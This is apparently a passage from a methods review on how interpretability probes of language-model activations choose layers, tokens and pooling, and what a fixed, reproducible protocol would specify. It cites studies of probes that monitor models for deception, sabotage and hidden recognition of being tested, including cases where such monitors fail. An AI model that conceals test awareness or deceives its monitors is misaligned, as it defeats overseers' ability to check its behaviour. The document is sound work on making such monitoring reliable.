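Sadeghi and Becker measured how much worse their probes performed at a fixed relative depth than at the best layer. They chose the best layer on one set of held-out data and compared it with the fixed layer on another. The fixed layer was at most 0.006 AUROC worse for any model and concept. Their probes performed about equally well over a wide range of layers, so the result may not hold for properties that probes detect well at only a few layers.

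### Choosing the earliest of several good layers

Qi and colleagues trained a probe at every layer and chose the earliest layer whose validation accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of the highest. They repeated this with five random seeds and took the median of the five chosen layers. They then refitted the probe at that layer on the combined training and validation data and froze it before their later experiments.

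They preferred early layers because the probe triggers a change to the model's attention, and they wanted to avoid intervening later than necessary. The 0.2-point margin corresponds to one example in 500, so on a validation set of fewer than 500 examples the rule would only break exact ties.

A similar rule selected layers 4 and 5 for two of the probes in von Klinski and colleagues, probably because the selection task was too easy to separate the layers. The probes of Qi and colleagues were 77–89% accurate at their best layers, so the task left room for layers to differ. The chosen layers were also stable across the five seeds, with the choices for a given probe never more than four layers apart. If a report gives only the rule, without the accuracy at each layer or the spread across seeds, readers can't tell which of these situations applied.

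### A layer chosen on the base model and then frozen

Donnelly and colleagues tested whether probes could detect that a model had recognised a test when its reasoning didn't mention it. They chose layers using the original model, Qwen3.5-27B, before it learned to produce the section sign. Choosing layers by how well the probes predicted the sign would have given the probes an advantage that a real monitor lacks. Another language model labelled passages where the original model wrote that it might be facing a test. For each of ten probes and eleven token positions, the researchers chose the layer with the highest AUROC on held-out examples of this kind. They then used that layer for the modified model on every benchmark.

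The selection procedure did not use the test labels. It also gave a fair baseline, because the same procedure chose the layer for 12 directions unrelated to testing.

The 110 layer choices vary widely. For a probe built from a single pair of prompts, the chosen layer was 2 at four tokens into the response and 36 at sixteen tokens. The choices vary less at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, where 13 of 30 are layer 36. Some of the variation may be due to chance. For example, the held-out data for probes of whether the model thinks someone is evaluating it contained only 43 positive sentences.

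The best layer might also differ between the two models. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* provides some evidence against this, because it reports that the best layer for truth probes was the same in the base and chat versions of every model family tested. But those probes detected the same property in both versions, whereas Donnelly and colleagues chose layers for awareness that the model expressed in words and tested them on awareness that did not appear in its reasoning.

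None of the methods in the study reliably predicted the section sign. Probing the wrong layer could explain part of the probes' failure, but the other methods failed too. The published plots for the lens and for activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) show the five versions with the highest median test scores. Selecting the best versions raises these methods' reported scores, so it can't explain their poor results.

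### A setting chosen after the sweep

In a sweep of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, Rubin and colleagues tried five layers for adding the vector, five strengths and up to 16 layers for reading the result, or about 275 combinations for the probe. They used two methods of selection. In the one used for their supporting results, they chose the best combination on two random seeds and scored it on the third, repeating this until each seed had been used for scoring. They warn that the three scores aren't independent, because each seed also helps to choose the settings for the other two.

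For the main result, they added the vector at layer 0 with a strength of 4 and read the probe at layer 24, a setting they say they chose after examining the sweep. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. Choosing the setting after the sweep can't produce a gap of 87 points. The finished base model also answered most accurately with this injection layer and strength, so they weren't picked to make the model look bad. The paper doesn't separately explain the choice of layer 24.

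The finished model's answers were 89.6% accurate when the vector entered at layer 0 but 37.7% accurate when it entered at layer 6. A reader who saw only the second figure could conclude that the model is bad at this task. Rubin and colleagues point this out.

They also ran an experiment with the main probe layer fixed in advance, using networks with random weights and different sentences for training and testing. When they added a vector at the highest strength, the probe identified the sentence 31.5% of the time, compared with 11.5% when they added no vector. This is better evidence for a modest effect than a sweep would be, because they did not search over layers to get the score.

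### What "held-out data" can mean

Many papers describe the data they used to select a layer or token as held out. This normally means that the probe wasn't trained on those examples, but the reported score may still come from them. Gilg and colleagues chose the layer and token by correlation on held-out data, and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* gives results for the best-performing layer. If a study used the same data to make the choice and to compute the score, the score has some selection bias.

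Held-out examples can also be too similar to the training examples to rank layers properly. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a probe that detects when a text contradicts what the model has memorised. Each example appears in the dataset twice, with and without the contradiction, and a random split often puts one version in the training data and the other in the test data. Such a leak could also explain the scores below 0.5 in Agarwal's pooling comparison.

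With the leaky split, which could separate the two members of a pair, accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, well below chance. When both members of each pair stayed on the same side, it was 0.56, and the best layer reached about 0.88. A layer that represents the topic well may score badly under the leaky split because the probe can more easily match a test example to its partner in the training data, which has the opposite label. A methods section could truthfully report "held-out accuracy" for both splits.

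*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a check for a similar leak in probes that predict how a model responds to an altered step in its written reasoning. Keeping all continuations of a question in the same data split changed accuracy by less than 2 points, so shared questions had contributed little to the original scores.

### What a stated token rule can leave out

The same study also tested its choice of token positions. The probes used activations from before, at and after the altered step, and removing any one of the three positions lowered accuracy by at most 1.8 points. The positions therefore carry overlapping information. The test always left two positions in place, so it doesn't show how well a probe would do with only one.

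Even an exact token rule can be applied to the wrong input. Many models expect a special token at the start of a text, and their chat template adds it automatically. If the researcher's code converts that text to tokens in the usual way, it may add the token again. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* reports this error in its tests on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. With the duplicate token, the probe at layer 18 had an AUROC of 0.534, indistinguishable from chance. Retraining the probe gave the same value, so reproducing the number would not have exposed the mistake.

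Removing the duplicate changed both the selected layer and the AUROC. The paper doesn't interpret the new score, because it has no random baseline for that model. The correction didn't change the token rule, and a reader could have found the difference only by checking the code.

Pooling can be ambiguous too. Zhang and colleagues score a transcript by its highest-scoring assistant token, but they set the false-alarm rate for single turns. Their transcripts average 16 turns. If false alarms were independent between turns, a rate of 1% per turn would result in false alarms on about 15% of honest 16-turn transcripts. Anyone using the detector would need to know whether the maximum covers a turn or a whole transcript at each stage.

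### The audit of five sparse-autoencoder papers

Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, audited how papers report their choice of token in a different kind of experiment. A sparse autoencoder represents an activation as a sum of many directions, called latents, most of which are inactive at any given token. To measure a latent's effect, researchers often subtract its contribution at one token and record how much the model's predictions change. A latent may be active at dozens or hundreds of tokens, so they have to pick one, usually the token where it is most active.

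The token at which a latent's effect is measured can depend on the autoencoder. Noël trained six autoencoders on the same model from the same starting weights, so that each latent could be matched across them. Two autoencoders gave the same token for a given latent only 13.9% of the time on Gemma 2 2B and 11.3% on Gemma 3 1B. Differences between autoencoders in a latent's measured effect accounted for 7.6% of the variance on Gemma 2 2B and 11.9% on Gemma 3 1B. Measuring every autoencoder at the same tokens reduced these shares to 0.0% and 2.4%, so some of the differences came from measuring the effect at different tokens.

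The audit covers five papers, published between 2023 and 2026, that switch off single latents and record the size of the effect. AI agents read the papers, and Noël checked the methods against the originals. According to the audit's text, none of the five reports the position where it measured the effect, but its table lists one, by Templeton and colleagues, as using "one curated token". The audit leaves out four other papers because they used a different kind of measurement.

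Noël stresses that a methods section shows only what researchers stated, so some of the five may have controlled the position without writing it down. In an earlier draft of the audit paper, Noël used the most active token without reporting it, because "it did not look like a choice". Noël concluded in that draft that a latent's causal importance isn't a property of the latent, but withdrew the claim after controlling the position.

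Five papers are too few to estimate a rate, and the result doesn't apply directly to probes. In these experiments, the autoencoder's activations determine the token, so the choice is easy to overlook, whereas someone who trains a probe has to specify the tokens in the code. All 14 probe studies describe their tokens at least in general terms.

In the 14 studies too, what a paper states can differ from what the researchers did. Kramár and colleagues may have had a good reason for their middle layer, and Zhang and colleagues may have chosen layer 27 on separate data. Rubin and colleagues get a worse entry in the first table because they disclosed when they fixed their main setting. Without that sentence, the entry would have been "not stated" for the same experiment.

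### What the NeurIPS checklist asks

Some conferences require authors to answer questions about their reporting. At NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, authors submit a checklist with their paper. One question in the 2025 version is whether the paper specifies all the training and test details necessary to understand the results, such as data splits, hyperparameters and how the authors chose them. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, and add a short justification. The full details may be in an appendix, the supplementary material or the code.

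A hyperparameter is a setting that the researcher fixes instead of letting training determine it, such as the penalty on large weights in logistic regression. The layer and the token rule both fit this definition. But researchers may think of the token rule as part of preparing the data, and neither layers nor tokens appear in the checklist.

Suppose researchers write that they trained a logistic regression on the last token at layer 20 and chose the layer on a validation set. They could reasonably answer yes. But readers still wouldn't know how many layers they tried, whether they compared other tokens, or whether the last token belongs to the reply or to the chat template. Even moving between two template tokens changed accuracy by 42 points on one of Fomin's datasets.

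A single answer also covers the whole paper. Zhang and colleagues mostly report on a benchmark of 477 tasks, and their probes are one experiment among several. Researchers with a paper like this might answer yes with the benchmark in mind. They also decide which details are necessary to understand the results, so they can truthfully answer yes even if they left out how they chose the token position because it seemed too obvious to mention.

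## What a fixed protocol would have to specify

A fixed protocol is a set of instructions that specifies every choice before the test begins. Two laboratories that follow it with the same model and data should get the same score. Published descriptions are often not detailed enough to ensure this.

Courts in the United States have a reason to ask for such instructions. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to consider, among other things, a technique's error rate and whether standards control its operation when deciding whether to admit scientific evidence. A measured error rate may not hold if the technique is run differently, and without standards an expert could run it in whichever way favours one side.

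### What existing standards leave out

Barez and colleagues end their review of probing with six standards. Researchers should compare a probe with one trained on random labels, prefer simple probes, test whether the model uses the information, show the trend across layers as well as the peak, distinguish decodability from causal use, and repeat the analysis with other seeds and data splits. None of the six mentions token position. Elsewhere in the review, Barez and colleagues warn that the choice of layer, component and token may confound experiments that swap activations, and they describe how researchers search for the token position that works best.

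A study could therefore meet all six standards without stating which tokens its probe reads, how it pools them or which data it used to choose the layer. The standards mainly concern what one may conclude from a probe, so they would need additions to specify how to repeat a measurement.

Adding one item at a time may not help much. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured this for circuits, which are subsets of a model's internal connections that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. It studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance and combined the options for seven choices, all taken from published code. A program then turned each circuit into a statement of the kind the EU's AI Act requires in technical documentation, such as that the behaviour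 depends on many components in early layers.

Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a statement. Mahale calculated how often two of these, drawn at random, disagree:

F = 1 − Σ n(c)(n(c) − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here n(c) is the number of combinations that lead to statement c, and N is the total. If six of ten analyses pointed to early layers and four to late ones, F would be 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or 53%. The measured rate was 73.2%. Of the combinations, 41% led to the most common statement, that the behaviour is in early layers, and 28% led to the next most common, that it is in late layers.

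The metric for scoring a circuit was the most influential single choice. Fixing it lowered disagreement to 59.4%, while fixing any one of the other six choices left it above 70%. Even when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, 27.1% of pairs disagreed.

The results also show that a protocol could fix a choice that has little effect on the disagreement. The method of disabling the other connections and the altered inputs it relies on together explained 79% of the variation in circuit size, yet fixing either one lowered the disagreement by at most 3 points. The equivalent mistake for a probe would be to worry about whether two laboratories select layer 20 or 21 when both layers give the same test score.

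These figures come from one small model and one task, and they weight every combination equally, including some that few analysts would pick. A circuit is also a selection from 32,491 connections, so two circuits can differ in far more ways than two probe scores can. The study supports writing down every choice, but it can't be used to estimate how much two probe studies would disagree.

### From the model to one number per reply

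A fixed protocol would first have to specify the model and its input. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a form that researchers complete before an experiment. They record the exact version of an open model, identified by a hash (a short code computed from the file), any quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits), and every prompt word for word. Quantization matters for probes because it changes the activations. Bajwa and Poesio, for example, ran their model in 8-bit form. A probe protocol should also include the token IDs that the model receives after the chat template is applied, which would reveal a duplicated start token.

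The protocol would have to specify exactly which activations the probe reads. A layer number isn't enough, because numbering conventions differ and "layer 20" can mean two different places. Reading the wrong vector can change a conclusion. An earlier analysis behind *Refit the Probe* (2026) suggested that Mamba, a non-transformer language model, had no layer where removing the probe's directions did much damage. But the experiment had removed them from different activations than those used to fit the probe. After the correction, removing them at layer 19 reduced the model's above-chance accuracy on a bracket-matching task by 46%.

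A protocol needs a token mask, which lists the exact positions the probe may use in each input. Bajwa and Poesio's masks contain a median of six tokens for deception and 58 for high-stakes prompts, so "mean pooling" averages about ten times as many vectors for high-stakes prompts as for deception. Publishing these counts also helps confirm that the code implements the token-selection rule correctly. For example, a count of zero would have revealed that the grammatical rule in Agarwal's comparison had failed.

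The protocol would have to specify the pooling formula for both training and testing, because a direction fitted to last-token activations can fail when applied to every token, as Sadeghi and Becker found. It would also have to state whether rescaling comes before or after pooling.

A fixed protocol would have to specify the numerical precision of the model's own calculation, the stored activations and the probe. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested the effect of the model's precision by running the same model in float32, bfloat16 and float16 and comparing verdicts on its behaviour in each test episode. The verdicts agreed with those from float32 in 88.4% of episodes for bfloat16 and 89.6% for float16, below the 95% required in advance. A probe that reads a fixed text should be less sensitive to precision, because when a model generates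 text, one changed token can alter everything it writes afterwards.

The probe's numerical precision matters even if the activations are identical, as the false pooling effect caused by bfloat16 showed. Rounding also creates ties. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025) points out that bfloat16 is especially coarse for scores converted to probabilities. Between 0.5 and 1, it can represent only multiples of 1/256. Raw scores of 6.5 and 7 become probabilities of 0.9985 and 0.9991, which both round to 1, so the probe can't rank the two replies. Ranking the raw float32 scores avoids this.

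*Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of fairness audits, measured such ties for two language models on an income-prediction task. Rounding the models' output scores to bfloat16 left 132 and 177 records exactly at the decision threshold, compared with 10 and 26 for float16. A probe protocol could copy two checks from the study, which catch settings that the software changes without a warning. Each run reads back the precision settings, then compares a sample matrix multiplication with a more precise calculation.

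### Selecting a layer and testing the selection

A fixed protocol would have to specify how to break ties between layers because, as *Refit the Probe* notes, choosing the highest point of a curve that has reached its ceiling "is decided by ties". Bajwa and Poesio's deception probe, for example, had a cross-validated AUROC of exactly 1.000 at layers 12 and 13, and their rule chose the earlier layer. They also kept both members of each pair in the same part of the data, which prevents the leak that can push scores below chance.

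A tolerance makes the rule less sensitive to tiny differences. Let a(ℓ) be the cross-validated AUROC at layer ℓ, and call a layer near-best if

a(ℓ) ≥ max a − δ

where δ is a margin such as 0.005. Batra and colleagues use the earliest near-best layer as one of their measures. Taking the middle one instead avoids a systematic pull towards shallow layers. If the near-best layers are 5, 6, 25, 26 and 27, the middle one is layer 25.

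The rule of von Klinski and colleagues chose layer 4 because the training task was easy, so a protocol needs a check that stops the procedure when too many layers reach the ceiling. The opposite failure is a probe that stays near chance at most layers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a last-token probe that worked at middle or late layers in five models. In a sixth, Nemotron3-49B, it separated tests from real use only in the first few layers and was near chance in the rest, so the researchers also reported an average over all prompt tokens for that model. This is sensible, but a protocol should name the alternative beforehand, because otherwise researchers can try several and keep the best.

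Shuffling the labels and repeating the entire sweep checks for a different risk. As in the earlier test with randomised models, the best real score should beat the best scores from the shuffled versions. This check wouldn't have caught the layer 4 problem, because the probe there did separate the labels.

After these checks, the researcher freezes the probe and scores the test data once. The frozen file can be small; Bajwa and Poesio's exported probes and steering directions take up about half a megabyte per behaviour. Vaccaro's form also includes a question about how many versions the researcher tried during development, since someone could try hundreds of settings and register only the best one. An honest answer shows readers how extensive the search was, though the form can't prevent a dishonest one.

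A detector that has to flag replies also needs a fixed threshold. In *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), a probe at layer 40 of Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.936 on one dataset but flagged none of the dataset's 139 lies at the threshold set by the benchmark's procedure.

An interval computed by resampling only the test examples doesn't account for the chance that different training data would have led to a different layer and direction. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, accounted for this kind of variation in circuits by repeating the whole discovery procedure on 100 resampled datasets. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared 56% of the connections that appeared in either. They tentatively suggest 80% as a minimum for calling a circuit stable.

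The same method works for probes if all copies of a resampled example stay in the same fold during cross-validation. Otherwise the probe is tested on examples it was trained on. Each resample also contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, which tends to lower the scores, so the spread of the scores is more useful than their average.

### One completed protocol

The following protocol is for a hypothetical example, a deception probe on a 40-layer chat model with 5,120 numbers in each vector. The margins and sample sizes are also examples, not established standards.

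| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Model | One checkpoint, identified by its hash; bfloat16 weights; no further quantization |
| Input | The model's own chat template, with one start token; all prompts in an attached file |
| Reading point | Residual stream after the MLP addition, before normalisation; embedding is 0, blocks are 1–40 |
| Token mask | All text tokens of the final reply, including punctuation; no template tokens |
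| Pooling | Mean of the token vectors, in training and testing |
| Precision | Activations converted to float32 before averaging; all probe arithmetic in float32; ranking by raw scores |
| Probe | Logistic regression on standardised averages; minimise the summed loss plus 5‖w‖², with no penalty on b |
| Selection data | 600 role-play scenarios, each with one honest and one deceptive reply |
| Selection rule | Five-fold cross-validation by scenario, with the folds in an attached file; middle layer within 0.005 of the best AUROC, or the lower of two middle layers |
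| Checks | Stop if more than 8 layers reach 0.995, if no layer reaches 0.65, or if any of 20 shuffled-label sweeps does as well |
| If a check fails | Repeat once with a named reserve dataset; if that fails too, report that the protocol gave no measurement |
| Threshold | The 20th-highest score among 2,000 separate honest replies; flag scores at or above it |
| Test | 400 new scenarios from another source, 800 replies, scored once with the frozen probe |
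| Interval | 200 resamples of the test scenarios, and 200 repetitions of selection and fitting on resampled training scenarios |

The formula in the "Probe" row is necessary because software packages define the penalty differently. Some average the loss instead of summing it, so with 1,200 replies the same setting can make the penalty over a thousand times as strong.

Suppose the frozen probe has a test AUROC of 0.842. Resampling the test scenarios gives a standard error of 0.014 and a 95% interval of 0.815–0.869. The scores of the 200 probes from the repeated selection, measured on the same test set, have a standard deviation of 0.015. The two sources of error are roughly independent, so the combined standard error is √(0.014² + 0.015²) = 0.021, which widens the interval to 0.802–0.882. The narrower interval covers only this probe's performance on similar scenarios, while the wider one also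 covers the variation from repeating the procedure with new training scenarios.

### How two laboratories would get the same result

Both laboratories first compare token IDs and masks, which must match exactly, and then the activations for ten reference replies. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) measures the difference between two versions of a vector as a fraction of the vector's length, and how fast this difference grows from one layer to the next. A difference that rises from 0.2% at layer 4 to 0.8% at layer 20 grows by about 9% per layer (a factor of 4^(1/16)). Gradual growth suggests rounding, while a sudden jump to 50% would suggest that one laboratory is reading a different point in the layer.

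Each laboratory then runs the selection. Small differences in the activations produce slightly different AUROCs, and all layers not in this table score lower.

| Layer | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| 19 | 0.886 | 0.887 |
| 20 | 0.889 | 0.888 |
| 21 | 0.888 | 0.889 |
| 22 | 0.886 | 0.886 |
| 23 | 0.882 | 0.882 |

A rule that takes the highest score would select layer 20 in laboratory A and layer 21 in laboratory B. With the 0.005 margin, both laboratories find layers 19–22 near-best and select layer 20. They could still disagree in other cases, because a layer at the edge of the margin could qualify in only one laboratory. Laboratory A therefore also publishes its selected layer and fitted weights, and laboratory B uses those weights to score the test replies. Laboratory B's own selection then serves as a check on laboratory A's.

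Pairing each of the test's 400 deceptive replies with each of its 400 honest ones gives 160,000 pairs. If laboratory A ranks 134,720 of them correctly and laboratory B 134,768, their AUROCs are 0.8420 and 0.8423. The difference is about a hundredth of the width of the wide interval above, or less.

This agreement does not show whether the probe detects deception. If the role-play data allowed a shortcut, both laboratories would measure that shortcut and still get closely matching results.

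### When the model changes

A new model produces new activations, so the laboratory has to redo the selection, refit the probe, reset the threshold and repeat the test. The layer can't simply be reused, as Wu and Wei show by testing a last-token truth probe on every layer of seven Qwen2.5 models, using 100,000 labels.

| Model size (parameters) | Best layer | Relative depth | AUROC gain over the last layer |
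|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 16 of 24 | 67% | 0.084 |
| 1.5 billion | 18 of 28 | 64% | 0.085 |
| 3 billion | 27 of 36 | 75% | 0.056 |
| 7 billion | 19 of 28 | 68% | 0.049 |
| 14 billion | 31 of 48 | 65% | 0.022 |
| 32 billion | 45 of 64 | 70% | 0.025 |
| 72 billion | 64 of 80 | 80% | 0.018 |

The best relative depth stays within a fairly narrow range, but it doesn't follow model size closely enough to predict the best layer in another model. A protocol could still limit its search to layers in that range, especially when there are few labels.

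Training settings seem to transfer better. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which describes four kinds of probe for detecting sabotage and deception, chose settings such as the learning rate on one Qwen model, then checked them against a full search on two other models. The original settings were the best available in five of eight cases. In the other three, their AUROC was lower than that of the best settings, by at most 0.0003 in two cases and by 0.028 in the third. A protocol could therefore keep the training settings but include a small search as a check.

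The laboratory also has to check the token rule and its mask, as the Nemotron case shows. A new chat template may change the activations even if the weights stay the same, so the laboratory has to at least rebuild the mask and repeat the test.

### Four designs and their costs

The completed protocol specifies a rule for selecting the layer and token position. A laboratory could instead use one setting every time, train a probe that learns how to weight layers or tokens, or report results for every setting in a grid. The table shows the number of fits for the imagined probe, excluding those needed for checks and intervals.

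| Design | Fits | Labels for selection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed setting | 1 | None | Can be poor on a new property or model |
| Fixed selection rule | 201 | Yes | Depends on suitable selection data |
| Learned weights | 3, with three seeds | Only for tuning | Needs more training labels; may fail on longer texts |
| Whole grid | 480 | None | Doesn't identify one probe to use |

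The selection rule needs 201 fits (40 × 5, plus a final one). The grid combines 40 layers with three token rules and four kinds of pooling. With the checks and the wide interval, the selection rule needs about 44,400 fits, or about 12 hours on one processor at one second per fit. Storage can be a bigger difference. The averaged activations of 1,200 replies take up about 1 gigabyte, but storing every token would take about 150 gigabytes for replies of 150 tokens.

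One fixed setting makes agreement between laboratories easiest, but it can substantially reduce probe performance. In *The Geometry of Lies*, the benchmark's probe at layer 20 had a mean AUROC of 0.682 over five datasets, compared with 0.778 for a probe trained with the same recipe at layer 40. Sadeghi and Becker lost almost no performance with their fixed relative depth, so the loss depends on the property being probed and the setting chosen.

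Learned weights replace the choice of layer or token with choices about training, though some methods still require part of the original choice. Two of the probes in *Telling FIBS* combine six separate probes, each at its own layer, so the researcher still has to pick those layers. Learning the extra weights also takes more data. On one model, Wu and Wei's all-layer probe overtook the last-token probe only after about 9,000 labels, and the imagined study has 1,200 labels.

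The whole grid is most useful for comparing methods. *The Reference Matters* (2026) compares two methods across layers, using classifiers that read a network's weights, not its activations. Over the middle 70% of layers in one family of image-recognition networks, the new method had a median accuracy of 87.7% and a minimum of 77.2%, while the older method had a median of 58.9% and a minimum of 55.7%. Since the new method's worst layer beats the older method's median, choosing a lucky layer can't explain its advantage.

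The median and the worst case depend on what the grid contains. For example, adding the embedding of the end-of-turn token would lower the worst AUROC to 0.5 for any probe. Researchers therefore have to define the grid in advance, as Vaccaro recommends, and report settings that failed. In Mahale's study, 52% of combinations produced no circuit. One of the four metrics had almost no failures, so it accounted for half of the remaining results instead of a quarter.

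For a detector intended for use, the fixed selection rule seems the best compromise if the selection data passes the checks. Plotting results for the other layers takes little extra work and lets readers see whether performance peaks narrowly at the selected layer.

### A fixed rule when no layer is best everywhere

One objection to a fixed protocol is that no setting is best on every dataset, and the evidence for this is strong. Mrykhin and Malykh found that the best layer varied with the kind of question. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found that the last token worked best for identifying environmental content, while maximum pooling worked best for social and governance content. Using one kind of pooling for all three tasks would have reduced accuracy on at least one.

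This is a good argument against fixing one layer for every use, but a protocol can still fix the rule that selects the layer. Bajwa and Poesio applied one rule to three behaviours and got a different layer for each, and another laboratory with their data could repeat all three selections.

The reply has limits. Under the rule, researchers choose the selection data instead of the layer, so two laboratories that both follow the protocol may select different layers if they use different role-play scenarios. They would then not be making the same measurement, which is why the completed protocol names its datasets. A researcher can also try several rules and keep the one that gives the best test score, which reintroduces selection bias.

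A fixed rule can still select a poor layer. To check, a laboratory can score the other layers after the frozen test and measure the gap between the best of them and the selected one. Selection bias makes this gap look somewhat too large, but it doesn't affect the reported score. If the gap is large on several new datasets, the laboratory should revise the rule and evaluate the new version on data that wasn't used to revise it.
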